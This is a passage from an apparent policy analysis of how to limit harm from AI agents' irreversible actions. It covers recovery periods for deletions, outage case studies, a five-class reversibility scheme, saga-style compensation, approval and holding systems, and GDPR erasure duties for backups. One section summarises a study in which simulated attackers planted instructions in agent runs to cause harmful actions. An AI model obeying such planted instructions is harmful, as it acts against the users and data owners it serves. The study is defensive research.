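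Google normally warns customers before it carries out a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper had not requested this one, so it got no warning. To cover cases like this, a rule requiring reversible deletions would have to apply to any deletion of customer data, including those that the platform's own software starts.

A recovery period also does little to help customers who can't reach the platform. The Pragmatic Engineer reported that in May 2026 Google blocked Railway's account, which took the whole hosting platform offline. Even if Railway had kept every deleted volume for a month, its customers would have needed a copy elsewhere to keep working that day.

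#### Restoring hundreds of customers at once

Atlassian had good backups, including immutable ones, which nobody can alter or delete before a set date. It regularly used them to restore data that customers had deleted themselves. But each of its databases held data from many customers, most of whom were still working normally. Atlassian couldn't roll back a whole database without discarding those customers' recent work, so it had to extract each deleted site's data and restore it separately. It had tools for doing this for a few sites, but not for hundreds.

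Atlassian's first method created a new site to replace each deleted one. The new sites had new ID numbers, so engineers had to replace the old numbers wherever they appeared in the data, including in apps from other companies. The process had about 70 steps and took around 48 hours for each batch. At that rate, restoring everyone would have taken three weeks.

After four days, the engineers devised a second method that recreated the old sites with their original ID numbers. This removed more than half of the steps, cut the time to about 12 hours per site and let them do more of the work in parallel. They used the first method for 112 sites and the second for the other 771. The deletion had also removed customers' contact details and the site addresses that the normal support form required, so many customers could not use it to reach Atlassian.

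Soft deletion would probably have avoided most of this work, because the sites and their ID numbers would still have existed. Atlassian's chief technology officer said the script could either soft-delete data, by marking it for deletion, or delete it permanently, and that it ran in the wrong mode (TechRadar, 2022). The permanent mode existed for legal compliance, but nothing stopped staff from using it for routine cleanup. Atlassian promised to make soft deletion universal, and in a progress report that November it announced an upcoming delay on deleting whole sites (Atlassian, 2022).

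A popular agent could create the same problem for a database host. If a faulty update made the agent delete the wrong databases, hundreds of the host's customers might need a restore on the same afternoon. A host that has tested restores only one at a time can't know how long the last customer would wait.

#### What a restore can miss

Staff at the Nottingham hospitals reported their mistake within minutes, and the trust recovered the notes, observations and test results that doctors needed. It could not fully recover the record of who had viewed the files between 2011 and 2022. As Heaton reports, the trust says it may be unable in most cases to confirm whether a particular person viewed a particular patient's record. A company investigating an agent would need similar logs to find out what else the agent had read or changed, so it should keep them where the agent can't delete them.

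Restoring a database can also leave it inconsistent with other systems. After Linear's restore, the software that sends changes to users' devices malfunctioned because it could not handle the database's change numbers going backward. GitLab raised all its ID counters by 100,000 so that new records would not reuse numbers from the lost hours. Its snapshot also lacked webhooks, the automatic messages that GitLab sends to other services, because GitLab removes them from test copies to avoid sending messages by accident. Engineers had to recover the webhooks from a second copy of the snapshot.

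## Actions that no recovery period can undo

A restore changes only the data that a platform holds. If an agent emails a customer and pays a supplier before anyone notices its mistake, restoring every deleted row won't remove the email from the customer's inbox or return the money. How much harm a deletion rule fails to cover depends partly on what counts as undoing an action.

### What the formal definition leaves out

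The idea of an inverse action has a more exact form in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) gives it in STRIPS, a notation in which a state is a set of facts and each action adds or removes some of them. Write *a*[*s*] for the state that results from doing action *a* in state *s*. Then *a* is uniformly reversible over a set of states *S* if there is one sequence of available actions π such that:

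π[*a*[*s*]] = *s* for every *s* in *S* in which the agent can do *a*

The choice of *S* matters, because deletion stops being reversible over *S* if soft deletion is off in even one of its states.

The definition also compares only the facts included in the model. Suppose an online shop's agent emails the customer list to the wrong supplier and then deletes the message from the sent folder. If the model covers only the shop's mailbox, the deletion restores the original state. If the model also records that the supplier has read the list, the agent cannot undo that.

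An agent that pays a supplier's $2,000 invoice twice can't take the money back itself, because only the supplier or a bank can return it. An agent that makes a file of orders public at 2 p.m. can make it private again at 3 p.m., but anyone who downloaded the file in between still has it. Revoking the token that the shop's website uses to take payments destroys no customer data, but somebody has to get a new token and install it wherever the shop used the old one, and by then some customers will have bought elsewhere.

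Cost is missing too. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, add it with the example of a shopping agent. Returning an item costs 10 units and every other action costs 1. If the agent puts an item in the cart, it can undo this for 1. If it places the order and the item ships, getting back to a full cart means returning the item, searching for it again and adding it again, for a total of 12. But the item may sell out between the search and the addition, and each failed attempt costs another 2. After *n* failures, the total is:

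cost of undoing the order = 12 + 2*n*

The order can be reversed in principle, but the cost of doing so has no upper limit and can't be known in advance. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that such actions may need human approval. A recovery period gives a deletion the kind of limit they want, at least while the period lasts and nobody has acted on the data being missing.

### Five classes of action

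Waghmare and Sufi apply similar distinctions to real tools. They sort each action into one of five classes, assuming that it succeeds as requested.

| Class | What someone can restore | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | An acceptable equivalent, at a known and limited cost | Ask first, or stay within an agreed budget |
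| R3, hard to recover | The earlier state, but only with another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing that would make up for the action | Never act without explicit authorization |

An email to an outsider is R4, even if the agent can delete the stored message. Changes to credentials are R3. A payment could be R2 if the shop has a reliable way to get a refund, and R4 if it doesn't.

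An action's class depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. A company can lower the deletion of a private file to R1 if its software first saves a copy and confirms that the copy was saved. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a payment or a disclosure. A mandatory recovery period would give all of a platform's customers roughly the same protection that the saved copy gives one company.

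Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools on 20 servers that use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. They put 333 tools in R0, the class for tools that change nothing. Of the other 203, they put 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, the irreversible class. More than half of the tools that change something are therefore classed as irreversible, though these figures don't measure how often agents use them. R4 includes tools that disclose information as well as tools that destroy data, and some of the 115 would move to a lower class if platforms kept what agents deleted.

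The labels are the authors' drafts, prepared with AI assistance, and they seem unreliable. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and assigned a class to 148. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft labels, while 67 were higher and six were lower. For 139 of the tools, Sufi approved AI-proposed ratings in batches, so even the matches don't independently confirm the draft labels.

The sample included all 31 tools with a draft label of R1, but Sufi rated only two tools R1. The number of tools in R4 rose from 34 to 65. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it.

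Tool developers can supply hints about a tool, such as whether it is read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own draft labels for 481 tools and found that the two put 118 tools in different classes. In 20 cases, an agent relying on the hints would have acted without asking when the draft label called for approval. A requirement that relied on developers' hints would therefore need someone to check them.

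#### What approvals would have caught

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their approval rule to 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The 1,209 runs without an attack produced the 1,904 interruptions mentioned earlier. In the other 949, a simulated attacker had planted instructions. In 29 of these, the attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible.

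| Rule | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 | Interruptions in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about the most severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about everything except reading | 18 | 1,895 |
| Waghmare and Sufi's rule | 29 | 1,904 |

The last rule caught 11 more harmful actions than the middle one because it treated opening a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read private data. Without that assumption, both rules caught 18. Asking only about severe actions would have cut interruptions by 43% but missed 20 of the 29 harmful actions. No real users were asked in this exercise, so it doesn't measure how many of the 29 they would have refused.

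Saving copies of files before changing them removed only one of the 1,904 interruptions for approval, because only one ordinary run contained a file change that qualified. An agent that mainly edits files would probably benefit much more. But for agents that deal with customers, bookings and payments, better file recovery may do little to reduce the number of decisions a person has to make.

### When an undo erases someone else's work

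Rolling back a shop's whole database can discard its later orders, and restoring a single file can erase later edits. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited one paragraph of a file and a colleague then edited another. In all four versions of the test, restoring the whole file from a snapshot removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work.

A three-way merge, which compares the original file with the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had edited the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. A more cautious rule restored the snapshot only if nobody had edited the file after the agent. It never erased later work, but any later edit meant that the agent's mistake stayed in the file.

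The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted both. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so by the planning definition this was a perfect reversal. In Git, an undo command was written on the assumption that the agent had made the latest change. A colleague had made a later one, so the command removed the colleague's change from the branch and left the agent's in place.

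The tests used small artificial files, and the changes always came one after another. They prove that such losses can occur, but they did not measure how common the losses are. Undoing a soft deletion carries less of this risk than rolling back a whole file or database, because it normally restores only what is missing. The risk returns when somebody has reused the deleted item's name. A rule could reduce it by requiring platforms to restore old data beside the current version instead of overwriting it.

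### Compensating for what has already happened

Database researchers met a similar problem long before AI agents. A database transaction normally succeeds or fails as a whole, but a long one can hold up everyone else who needs the same data. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting it into a series of shorter transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, that other work can run between. If a later step fails, the database runs compensating transactions, written *C* here, to make up for the steps already done. The whole series, called a saga, therefore ends in one of two ways:

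- Every step succeeds: *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ
- The step after *T*ⱼ fails: *T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁

The drawback is that other people can see and use the result of each step before anyone knows whether the whole saga will succeed.

Cloudflare, which runs websites and software for other companies, added sagas to its Workflows service in 2026. Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau, in *How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows*, explain them with a transfer between two banks. Suppose the amount is $500:

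1. The program debits $500 from an account at Bank A.
2. It credits $500 to an account at Bank B.
3. It emails both account holders.

If the credit fails, the program can't erase the debit, because Bank A has already completed it. Instead, it has Bank A credit the $500 back. This corrects the customer's balance, but the statement shows two extra entries, and the refund doesn't reverse a rent payment that bounced in the meantime.

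Developers write each compensating action next to the step it compensates for, and Cloudflare runs these actions in reverse order of when the steps started. It also runs the one for the step that failed, since a bank may have moved the money before the connection dropped. Each compensating action also has to be safe to repeat. The program attaches a unique key to the refund so that the bank can recognize a repeated request and not pay twice. In the example, the email has no compensating action.

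Compensation can also fail. Suppose both banks have moved the money, but the email step fails after the recipient has emptied the account at Bank B. The program can't take the $500 back from that account. After several attempts, Cloudflare stops without running the remaining compensating actions, so Bank A never refunds the sender. The recipient has the money, but the program has recorded the transfer as failed, so anyone who starts it again may pay twice.

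The hand-written code that Kavitha and colleagues offer for comparison would alert an engineer and continue. Bank A would then refund the sender while the recipient kept the $500, so someone else would have to cover the loss. A person has to resolve the problem in either case.

The order in which steps happen can also cause problems. arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, warns that a charge may go through after the program has stopped waiting for it and issued a refund. It also advises against putting an email or payout early in a saga, where a later failure would require reversing it.

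#### When the reply gets lost

Agents do badly when they can't tell whether an action succeeded. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested what happens when a service carries out a request but its reply never arrives. An agent that has charged a customer $1,200 may see only a timeout, assume the charge failed and try again.

The agents completed 83.5% of tasks without such faults. When the researchers added a lost reply to tasks the agents could otherwise complete, the agents succeeded only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an action in 53.3% of trials. The main study used two small open models, much weaker than today's best, but commercial models showed a similar gap.

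In the three test tasks where the service supported unique keys, like the one in Cloudflare's example, agents that used them recovered every time and duplicated nothing. Most of the other services ignored the keys, so the overall improvement was modest and not statistically significant. Agents and their developers can't fix this alone, because the service has to recognize the key. Lawmakers could reduce the harm from duplicate payments more by requiring payment services to recognize repeated requests than by requiring any recovery period.

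*Revisable by Design* argues that an agent with a better planner still can't unsend an email or reverse a settled payment, so the only way to reduce the harm from such actions is to change the tools. Developers can add compensating actions, make actions reversible by default or move irreversible steps to the end of the task. This supports putting duties on platforms, which control many of the tools, but those duties could include more than keeping deleted data.

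### What rollback systems for agents have achieved

Few researchers have built ways for agents to undo their work. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and found some form of rollback in 27, or about 6%. Many of the 435 are about memory and had no particular reason to include rollback.

Some of the 27 restore an agent's own memory, some compensate for a half-finished task, and some try to reverse effects on the outside world, which Ding and colleagues consider the rarest and most important kind. None reports how often recovery succeeds, how much it loses and what resources it uses.

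Newer experiments do measure whether rollback helps agents finish their work. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, saved an agent's files and conversation at every step, so that a stuck agent could return to an earlier step with a note about what had gone wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised the success rate of agents using GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. The researchers also gave agents another chance at 50 failed runs. Agents that could rewind completed 30% of them, compared with 8% for agents that could only continue from where they had failed.

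In one task, an agent chose the wrong setting and overwrote six test files it was supposed to leave unchanged. It rewound to just before the mistake, which restored the files and kept its earlier repairs. An agent that could only start over lost those repairs each time and failed after 26 restarts. When Zhuang and colleagues rewound only the conversation, without restoring the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, well below that of agents with no rewind at all.

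This is good evidence for keeping old versions of files, but the test software notified the agents each time their work failed a check. Most agents don't get that feedback and may never learn that they deleted the wrong thing. AgentRewind also restores only the agent's working folder, so it can't undo a network request or a call to an outside service.

Rollback has also helped agents that repair cloud systems. STRATUS records its actions so that it can reverse a repair that makes things worse. Chen et al. (2025) report that STRATUS fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of test problems.

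Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tried blocking actions that agents could not reverse. A person first writes down how to undo each tool's effects. The software then looks for a way to reverse what the agent wants to do and scores each step of the reversal from 0 (impossible) to 1 (exact). The score for the whole reversal is that of its weakest step:

score = min(score of step 1, …, score of step *n*)

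The software blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. A single step scoring 0.7, perhaps because of a cancellation fee, would be enough to block it, even if every other step could be reversed exactly.

Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 pairings of model and company. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but in retail the score of one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Many customers want things that are hard to reverse, so an agent that refuses them all isn't much use. The scores measure completed tasks, not whether the blocking prevented any harm.

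### How much harm a deletion rule can reach

*Revisable by Design* uses the share of an agent's tools that are harmless or fully reversible as a simple measure of how easily the agent can change course. Suppose the online shop's agent has ten tools. Six only read data, one edits drafts, one deletes files, one sends emails and one makes payments. If deletions are permanent, seven of the ten are harmless or reversible. A recovery period raises that to eight but no higher, because the other two tools send messages and money outside the shop.

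Public incidents give a rough idea of how much damage a rule on deletions could address. Deletions were 47% of the real-world damage cases that Cyera counted, and 30% of the incidents in its three main categories. A rule that also covered data that agents overwrite or corrupt might reach 64% of the real-world damage cases.

These shares are closer to upper limits than to estimates of what a rule would save, because a rule wouldn't help with deletions on people's own computers or those noticed too late. Cyera's bias toward dramatic accidents probably inflates the shares too, and its count treats a lost test file the same as a lost company database. Still, a rule that might help with a third to a half of known incidents is worth considering, as long as nobody treats it as a complete answer.

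### Holding back what nobody can undo

When a recovery period can't undo an action, the protection has to come before the action takes effect. Platforms should require approval or a delay before an agent messages outsiders, makes private data public, sends a payment that only the recipient can return, or revokes access that other systems depend on. They should do the same for permanent deletion and for any change that shortens or switches off a recovery period, since these make a reversible mistake irreversible.

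Some email services offer an "undo send" button, which works because the service waits a few seconds before sending. Users may barely notice a delay this short, but it helps only if somebody is watching, and an agent may be working while its owner sleeps.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that holds an action it can't undo until the rest of the task is ready. For example, an agent might book a flight, a hotel and a car, then write a confirmation email. The software makes the bookings at once, because it can cancel them, but it holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

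In a test with 500 emails that should have gone out and 500 that should not, Atomix sent all of the first group and none of the second. This depended on correct labels. If a developer had marked email as reversible, Atomix would have sent every message immediately. Atomix also doesn't check whether an email is going to the right person, so someone has to add that check. If a task ends with both a payment and an email, one may go through and the other fail. No software between the agent and the two services can rule this out.

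*Cordon* (2026) describes a similar system that holds irreversible effects until it can check the task as a whole. This could catch problems that a person approving one step at a time would miss. For example, reading the payroll and emailing a supplier are each normal for an agent, but emailing the supplier after reading the payroll may leak payroll data.

Holding an action creates a new risk, because the facts may change while it waits. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies checks that software makes just before an agent's action takes effect. The simplest check stops the action if anything has changed since the agent last looked, but this also blocks actions that are still safe. Suppose a manager approves an $80 refund at 2 p.m. and the agent is due to send it at 3 p.m. The software should stop the payment if a colleague refunds the customer at 2:30, but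 not if the colleague only corrects a typo in the customer's address.

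## Erasure duties under data-protection law

Some deletions must be permanent. If a former customer asks an online shop to erase her data and the shop's database host keeps it for another month, the shop may be breaking data-protection law. But the shop can also break the law by losing customer data it should have been able to restore. Both duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that the UK has kept in a very similar form.

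### Two duties in one law

The GDPR puts most of its duties on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. A company that handles the data on a controller's behalf is a processor. In this example the shop is the controller and the database host is a processor, so the shop has to answer the customer even though the host stores the data.

Article 5(1)(e) forbids controllers from keeping data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), notes that the law sets no fixed period, so controllers must set their own. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure on six grounds, for example when the controller no longer needs the data. If one applies, the controller must erase the data "without undue delay". There are exceptions. In one ICO example, an employer can refuse a former employee's request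 to erase everything because it must still disclose salary details to the tax authority.

Other GDPR articles protect data that somebody still needs. Article 5(1)(f) requires controllers to guard against accidental loss, destruction or damage. Article 4(12) includes accidental or unlawful destruction, as well as leaks, in its definition of a personal data breach. Where the risk calls for it, Article 32(1)(c) requires controllers and processors to be able to restore data promptly after an incident.

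If an agent wipes a shop's customer table, the shop may have to report a data breach even though nobody stole anything. It must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the loss, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Restoring the data within an hour might make a report unnecessary, but a permanent loss of medical or financial records would almost certainly require one.

The duty to make deletions reversible and the duty to erase usually apply to different data. When an agent deletes something by mistake, the company normally still needs it and nobody has asked for its erasure, so a recovery period helps the company comply with data-protection law. The duties conflict when the company meant to delete the data and was legally required to.

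Regulators have punished both failures. The Finnish authority fined a parking company €75,000, partly for keeping data it no longer needed, and a court later cut the fine to €70,000. Denmark's regulator recommended a fine of 1.5 million kroner for the furniture retailer IDdesign, according to *Datatilsynet indstiller møbelfirma til bøde på 1,5 mio. kr*, an article by the Danish law firm Njord Law. Three of the retailer's stores still used an old system that held data on about 385,000 customers and had no deletion dates.

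### A fine for destroying records

Birthlink is a Scottish charity that helps people separated by adoption to find their relatives. In 2021 it was running out of space in its filing cabinets, so it shredded files on people it had already matched. Some files contained photographs and handwritten letters from birth parents. The UK regulator, the ICO, fined the charity £18,000, down from a proposed £45,000 (*Penalty Notice Birthlink*, 2025). Decision Marketing's *Action against tiny Scottish charity sparks huge ICO row* calls it the regulator's first fine for destroying personal data and reports that some data-protection professionals thought it harsh for such a small organization.

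The often-quoted figure of 4,800 records is an estimate. Birthlink kept no list of what it shredded, so it multiplied 24 drawers by about 200 files each. Birthlink thinks fewer than 10% of the files held something irreplaceable, but the regulator gave that estimate limited weight because the files Birthlink sampled may differ from the ones it destroyed.

The regulator's two accounts differ on who approved the shredding. The ICO's *Charity fined following destruction of irreplaceable personal records* (2025), a press statement, describes an agreement after a board meeting in February 2021. The penalty notice dates the decision to a management meeting on February 2. Birthlink accepts that it needed clear board approval and apparently never sought it. The notice is the better source because it is the legal decision and cites the minutes.

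The notice treats destruction as a use of personal data that, like any other use, needs a lawful basis, and Birthlink could not show one. It had no policy on keeping or destroying records, no proper approval process and no data-protection training for staff. The ICO concluded that these measures would have cost little and would probably have prevented the loss. It also cited its own security guidance, under which an organization should be able to recover personal data it accidentally loses or destroys.

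The case involved paper files and people, so it sets no rule for databases or AI agents. But the same articles would apply to a company whose AI agent destroyed customer records without authority and left no copy.

The dates also show the limits of a recovery period. According to minutes from May 25, staff had removed the files from the cabinets on April 15 but had not yet destroyed them, and 40 bags were due for shredding on May 27. The press statement, however, says some records were probably destroyed in April. If the minutes are right, many of the files sat in bags for six weeks, and anyone could have taken them out. Staff had raised concerns about shredding photographs and cards, but nobody checked the bags. Birthlink's leaders learned what was missing only after an inspection in August 2023, more than two years later.

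### What regulators found in 2025

In 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, coordinated a review by 32 authorities of how organizations handle the right to erasure. The EDPB says nine of them ran formal investigations and 23 gathered facts. Its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) reports the results from 764 controllers.

Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers had no procedure for erasing a person's data from backups and waited for them to expire or be overwritten. Some never removed personal data from backups at all and had no way to stop it from returning after a restore, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB report on the right to erasure*.

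The EDPB accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable, because companies need intact copies after an attack or other incident. It wants companies that leave their backups unchanged to keep track of erasure requests and apply them to any system they restore. It recommends that controllers follow established standards for destroying data and check that the data has been erased. It has not yet settled what "without undue delay" means for backups, and lists this as a subject for further guidance.

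Some companies also confused hiding data with erasing it. They let people delete an account or an app, but kept the data in their internal systems and believed they had complied. A shop that soft-deletes customers by filling in a deleted_at column has the same problem if it never removes the rows.

Retention periods were also a problem. One controller took the longest period that applied to any of its activities and used it for all of them. A company that keeps every backup for seven years because its tax records must be kept that long would be making a similar mistake.

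Many controllers anonymize data instead of deleting it, often because they want to keep statistics. This is lawful if nobody can identify the person anymore. Several authorities found controllers that had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which is not enough. If a shop changes a customer's name from "Ana" to "customer 1" but keeps her address and orders, anyone who reads the record can still work out who she is.

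One practice that the EDPB describes as interesting closely resembles a recovery period. When a retention period ends, one controller's software collects all of the person's data from its systems and moves it to a separate system that employees cannot access. A month later, the software permanently erases it. The EDPB also lists a more general version among its examples of good practice. This suggests that regulators can accept a short delay if the data is properly inaccessible, though in this example the process began when a retention period ended rather than when a person requested erasure.

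The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers. Fewer than one in ten responded, and more than half of the respondents were public bodies, so the study is not representative. Its recommendations aren't binding.

### Regulators disagree about backups

The GDPR covers data in backups just as it covers live data. Regulators differ on what a company must do when it can't easily remove one person's data from a backup.

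In Denmark, a company must delete single records from a backup if it can do so without risking damage to the rest. If it can't, the law firm Njord Law advises it to note which data it should have deleted, leave the backup alone and take the note into account if it ever restores that backup. The firm argues that repeatedly opening and editing backups could corrupt them, which it considers a greater risk than keeping a few old records a little longer. It says the Danish regulator, Datatilsynet, has confirmed this approach. The regulator's inspection form, *Spørgeskema om procedurer for sletning i forbindelse med behandling af personoplysninger*, is consistent with this, since it includes a question about how companies stop deleted data from returning after a restore.

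Poland's regulator, UODO, is stricter. In *Usuwanie danych z kopii zapasowych systemów informatycznych* (2025), it argues that storing a backup is a use of personal data and that Article 17 has no exception for systems that can't delete single records. The company must therefore erase the data from its backups too, without undue delay. UODO cites a government guide that suggests restoring the backup, deleting the record and making a new backup, though the guide describes this as rather time-consuming.

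The Polish reading follows the text of the law more closely, but it is hard to reconcile with immutable backups. The backups that best protect a company from a runaway agent are therefore the most likely to break the Polish rule. UODO responds that companies should choose backup systems that can erase data.

Under California's regulations, a business that receives a deletion request may delay deleting data on an archived or backup system until it restores that system to active use, or next accesses or uses it for a sale, disclosure or commercial purpose.

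| Regulator or state | May erased data stay in a backup until it expires? | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| UK, ICO | Usually, if the company uses the backup for nothing else and tells the person | Guidance |
| Denmark, as reported by Njord Law | Yes, if the company can't safely remove single records and deletes them again after a restore | Regulator's position |
| Poland, UODO | No | Regulator's position |
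| Europe-wide, EDPB | Sometimes, but the limits are unclear | Non-binding recommendations |
| California | Yes, until the business restores the backup or uses it for one of the listed purposes | Binding regulation |

A platform with customers in all these places can't assume one backup policy will satisfy everyone. Courts may also disagree with the regulators, whose guidance doesn't bind them.

### Is soft-deleted data "beyond use"?

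The UK approach depends on putting data "beyond use", which means the organization keeps the data secure and doesn't use it for anything until the data is deleted. The ICO applies the phrase to backups that a company can't overwrite immediately. The company may keep them only until it replaces them on an established schedule, and it must be "absolutely clear" with people about what will happen to their data.

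The fullest definition comes from guidance that the regulator issued in 2012 under an older law. Pinsent Masons' *Firms do not always need to delete personal data*, from a law firm's news service, quotes its four conditions. The organization:

- can't use the data, or won't try to use it, in any decision about the person or in any way that affects them
- gives no other organization access to it
- protects it with appropriate security
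- commits to deleting it permanently if or when that becomes possible.

In return, the regulator said it would take no action over how long the organization kept the data and would not require it to give copies to people who asked to see their records. A court could still order the organization to produce the data.

A backup that nobody opens can meet these conditions fairly easily, but soft-deleted data that an ordinary administrator can restore with a click probably can't. The first condition allows for a promise not to use the data, but Luke Scanlon, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, doubted that other regulators would accept one. Such a promise is also easy to break by accident, since one careless query can put deleted customers back on a mailing list.

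The last condition is an even bigger problem because it was written for organizations that can't yet delete the data, whereas a shop with soft deletion usually can and has decided to wait. In its guidance for law enforcement, *The right to erasure and the right to restriction*, the ICO similarly treats putting data beyond use as the fallback when deletion isn't technically possible.

Osborne Clarke's *New ICO guidance on deleting personal data* explains that the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued its 2012 guidance partly in response to organizations that told people their data was gone when they could still reinstate it. According to Technology Law Dispatch's *The UK Information Commissioner's Office issues new guidance on the deletion* (2012), the regulator wanted organizations to treat retrievable archives like live data. The ICO's *Practical methods for destroying documents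 that are no longer needed* says that an organization that deletes data in order to destroy it shouldn't be able to recover it from its recycle bin.

The answer might be different if only two or three named people could restore the data, and if the platform logged each restore and deleted the data on a fixed date. The UK regulator might accept this arrangement for a short time. No court ruling or published decision discussed here settles the point.

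### Seventy days to erase one customer

Suppose that on March 1, Ana, a former customer, asks the shop to erase her data. The shop soft-deletes her record on day 5, with a 30-day recovery period. It also makes a full backup every day, including soft-deleted rows, and keeps each backup for 35 days.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 1 | Ana's request arrives |
| 5 | March 6 | The shop soft-deletes her record |
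| 31 | April 1 | The shop's deadline to respond |
| 35 | April 5 | The record is permanently deleted from the live database |
| 70 | May 10 | The last backup containing it expires |

The delays add up because every backup made during the recovery period contains a fresh copy of the hidden record:

last copy gone = day of soft deletion + recovery period + life of each backup = 5 + 30 + 35 = day 70

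A controller has one month to tell the person what it has done about their request. The ICO counts from the day the request arrives to the same date in the next month, so the deadline for Ana's request is April 1. A controller can take up to two more months if a request is complex or the same person has made several requests, but a long recovery period doesn't make Ana's request complex.

On April 1 her record is still in the live database, so the shop can't truthfully tell her it has erased the record. With a 20-day recovery period, the live copy would be gone by day 25, in time for the reply. That may still be too slow, because the one-month limit applies to the reply, and Article 17 separately requires erasure without undue delay. If the shop could have deleted her record on day 5, it would have to explain why it waited until day 25.

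If the shop permanently deletes the record on day 5, the last backup expires on day 40. The shop could tell Ana by April 1 that her data is gone from its live systems and will be gone from its backups by April 10. The UK regulator would probably accept this, as would the Danish one if the shop can't safely edit its backups, but the Polish regulator would not.

Routine deletion is easier to plan. In this example, the last copy disappears 65 days after the soft deletion. If the shop has decided that it needs order records for two years, it should either soft-delete them 65 days before the two years end or show that it needs to keep the copies for the extra 65 days for security and include that time in its retention policy.

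### Ways to satisfy both duties

#### A separate route for legal erasure

The most direct remedy is a second kind of deletion request that skips the recovery period. Controllers could use it after confirming that they must erase somebody's data, and ordinary deletions would stay recoverable. In the example, the last copy would be erased on day 40 instead of day 70.

A route for immediate erasure needs strong checks, since an agent or a thief could use it to destroy data. An ordinary API token shouldn't be enough. A platform could require a credential that the agent doesn't hold, or a named person's approval. It could also limit how much one request can delete. An erasure request normally concerns one person, so a request to erase 40,000 people's data should at least trigger a delay.

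A database host can't apply that limit itself if it doesn't know which rows belong to Ana. But the host's recovery period may cause little trouble. The shop erases Ana's data by deleting rows, and a rule that made hosts keep deleted volumes or whole databases would preserve those rows only in backups.

The conflict is greater for file stores, where a single file may be a scan of someone's passport. Google Cloud keeps deleted files for seven days by default, well within the month allowed for a response. But a company that chose the 90-day maximum for safety would have no quick way to carry out an erasure, because it couldn't permanently delete individual files early.

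#### Restricted access

Hiding data is useful while a company decides whether it must erase it. The company may need to check who made the request and whether it must keep some records for tax or a legal claim. Article 18 of the GDPR lets people restrict the use of their data in some situations, and the EDPB suggests restricting data while the controller assesses an erasure request.

A soft deletion can do this if the company also limits who can see and restore the record. The shop could hide Ana's record on day 5, finish its checks on day 12 and then delete the record permanently. If it found during that week that it had hidden the wrong Ana's record, it could restore it.

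The restriction gives the shop less legal protection once it has decided to grant the request. The ICO's *Disposal and deletion*, part of an audit toolkit, recommends moving records out of reach when a system can't delete them, but doesn't present this as an alternative for systems that can.

#### Cryptographic erasure

With cryptographic erasure, a company encrypts data and later destroys the key. To handle individual requests, the shop gives each customer a separate key and encrypts their data before saving it, so every backup contains only the encrypted version. When Ana asks for erasure, the shop destroys her key, and all the copies become unreadable at the same time, including those in backups that nobody can edit.

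Of the four remedies, only this one reaches such backups before they expire. But it works only if no copy of the key survives. If the shop keeps its keys in the same database as its orders, the daily backups also contain the keys, and anyone who restores a backup can read Ana's data again.

The keys also need protection, because an agent that deleted all of them would destroy every customer's data in one step. Suppose the shop stores the keys separately and keeps backups of them for seven days. If it deletes Ana's key on day 5, the last copy expires on day 12, which is 58 days sooner than in the original example. If an agent deletes every key by mistake, the shop has a week to notice. AWS's key service similarly waits at least seven days before destroying a key.

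Cryptographic erasure doesn't erase copies of data outside the encrypted system. Ana's address may also be in an exported spreadsheet, a search index, an error log or an email to a courier.

It is legally uncertain whether destroying the encryption keys to personal data counts as erasing it. The GDPR doesn't mention this method. The best argument for it is that data nobody can decrypt no longer identifies anyone, so it is in effect anonymous. That depends on how strong the encryption is and whether every copy of the key is gone. The EDPB is still working on guidelines on anonymization, so a company that relies on this method should keep evidence of how it destroyed the keys and let the encrypted copies expire as well.

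#### A list of erasures to repeat

The last remedy deals with restoring data from backups. Suppose the shop permanently deletes Ana's record on March 6. On March 20 it discovers that an agent has been corrupting orders since March 5, so it restores the database from the March 4 backup. This brings back Ana's record as an active customer, and the shop sends her the next newsletter.

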